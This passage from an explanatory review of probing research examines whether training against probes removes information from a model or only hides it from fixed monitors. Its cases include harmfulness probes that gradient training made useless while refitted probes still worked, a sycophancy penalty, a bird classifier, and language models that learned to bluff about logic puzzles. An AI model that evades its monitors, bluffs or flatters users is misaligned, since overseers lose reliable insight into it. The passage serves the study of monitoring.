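| Original probe, after training with a reward only | 0.84–0.86 | 0.87–0.90 |

When training passed gradients through the probe, the original probe became nearly useless as a monitor, but a newly fitted one could still recover the information. The original probe kept most or all of its accuracy when training used its output only as a reward. Both results held on the two harmfulness models, although Fel and colleagues ran each of those settings only once.

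Longer training with gradients reduced the original probe's AUROC on Mistral to 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Reversing its scores would give 0.70, and refitted linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87. Nonlinear probes added at most 0.04 to that, about as much as they added in a model trained without the harmfulness penalty, so there was little sign that the missing information had moved into a form that linear probes can't detect.

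A third experiment reduced sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. Fel and colleagues penalized a model during DPO for basing its preferences on a "sycophancy" direction. The original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a newly fitted probe perfectly separated sycophantic answers from others.

As with the logic puzzles, the text itself supplies the evidence in these experiments, so they say little about memorized facts.

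### An apparent erasure

Fel and colleagues' clearest case of lost information comes from an image model they trained to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In the training photographs, every landbird appeared on land and every waterbird on water. Without correction, the model relied on the background, and its accuracy fell to 51.6% on the hardest combination of bird and background. Penalizing this reliance at the model's last layer raised that accuracy to between 93% and 97.7%.

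Some of the penalties left the background easy to read from that layer. With the penalties that gave the highest accuracy, neither the original probe nor a refitted nonlinear one could reliably tell land from water, so the model appears to have stopped representing the background there. This helped with the task, because the background had been misleading the model. It also shows that training can remove information from a hidden state, not just rearrange it.

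A different intervention at a middle layer hid the information from linear probes without erasing it. The original linear probe's AUROC fell to 0.44 and a refitted one reached only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Linear probes worked again two layers later.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale in the language models that learned to bluff about logic puzzles. *Honesty Is a Race* reports that the frozen probe's AUROC was as low as 0.92 at the layer the researchers had chosen in advance, but between 0.99 and 1.00 two layers earlier. The apparent slight loss of information was mostly limited to the chosen layer.

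The way researchers label a probe's training examples can also create an apparent loss. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) discusses several cases in which truth probes did worse than guessing, including an average AUROC of 0.376 after reinforcement learning that hadn't used the probe. If a researcher fits a probe on yes/no questions that the model is told to answer truthfully, the true answer and the instructed answer are always the same, so the probe may learn either. If the model is later told to lie, the two answers are opposites. A probe that tracks the instructed answer with an AUROC of 0.9 will then have an AUROC of 0.1 for the truth, although the model's information about the truth hasn't changed. The paper reports that a linear probe can still recover the truth in such cases, but doesn't claim that the model believes or uses it.

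### Text, cheap readers and weights

The findings differ in which carrier the researchers measured and in how hard anyone tried to get the information back.

| Finding | Measured in | Attempt at recovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive stories after DPO | Text | Higher temperature | More variety, but broken text |
| Survey answers less varied than people's | Answer probabilities | Training on people's answers | Variety returned, perhaps newly learned |
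| Opposing view no longer available on request | Answer probabilities and text | Training on recognition questions | Success on over 90% of new dilemmas |
| Lower exam and mathematics scores after DPO | Answers to tests | None | Unknown |
| Original probe fails after training with gradients | Hidden states | Refitted linear probe | Nearly complete recovery |
| Background unreadable at a middle layer | Hidden states | Nonlinear probe | Nearly complete recovery |
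| Background unreadable at the last layer | Hidden states | Nonlinear probe | Failure |

The loss of variety and opposing views occurs in the text a model produces. For people who have only that text, the loss can be complete in practice, because they won't ask the same question 25,000 times to find the second most popular opinion. The failures of the original probes are losses for simple methods of reading the model's internal states. They matter to a company that relies on a fixed monitor, but the company can repair the monitor with a modest number of new labelled examples. The bird classifier's last layer is the only case here in which stronger methods also failed, and even there the photograph and the earlier layers may still contain the missing information.

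None of these studies establishes that knowledge was lost from the weights. The most likely losses are those behind the drops in exam and mathematics scores, and the trivia that models could not recall after medical fine-tuning, even with worked examples. Deeb and Roger's retraining test would be the natural way to check these cases.
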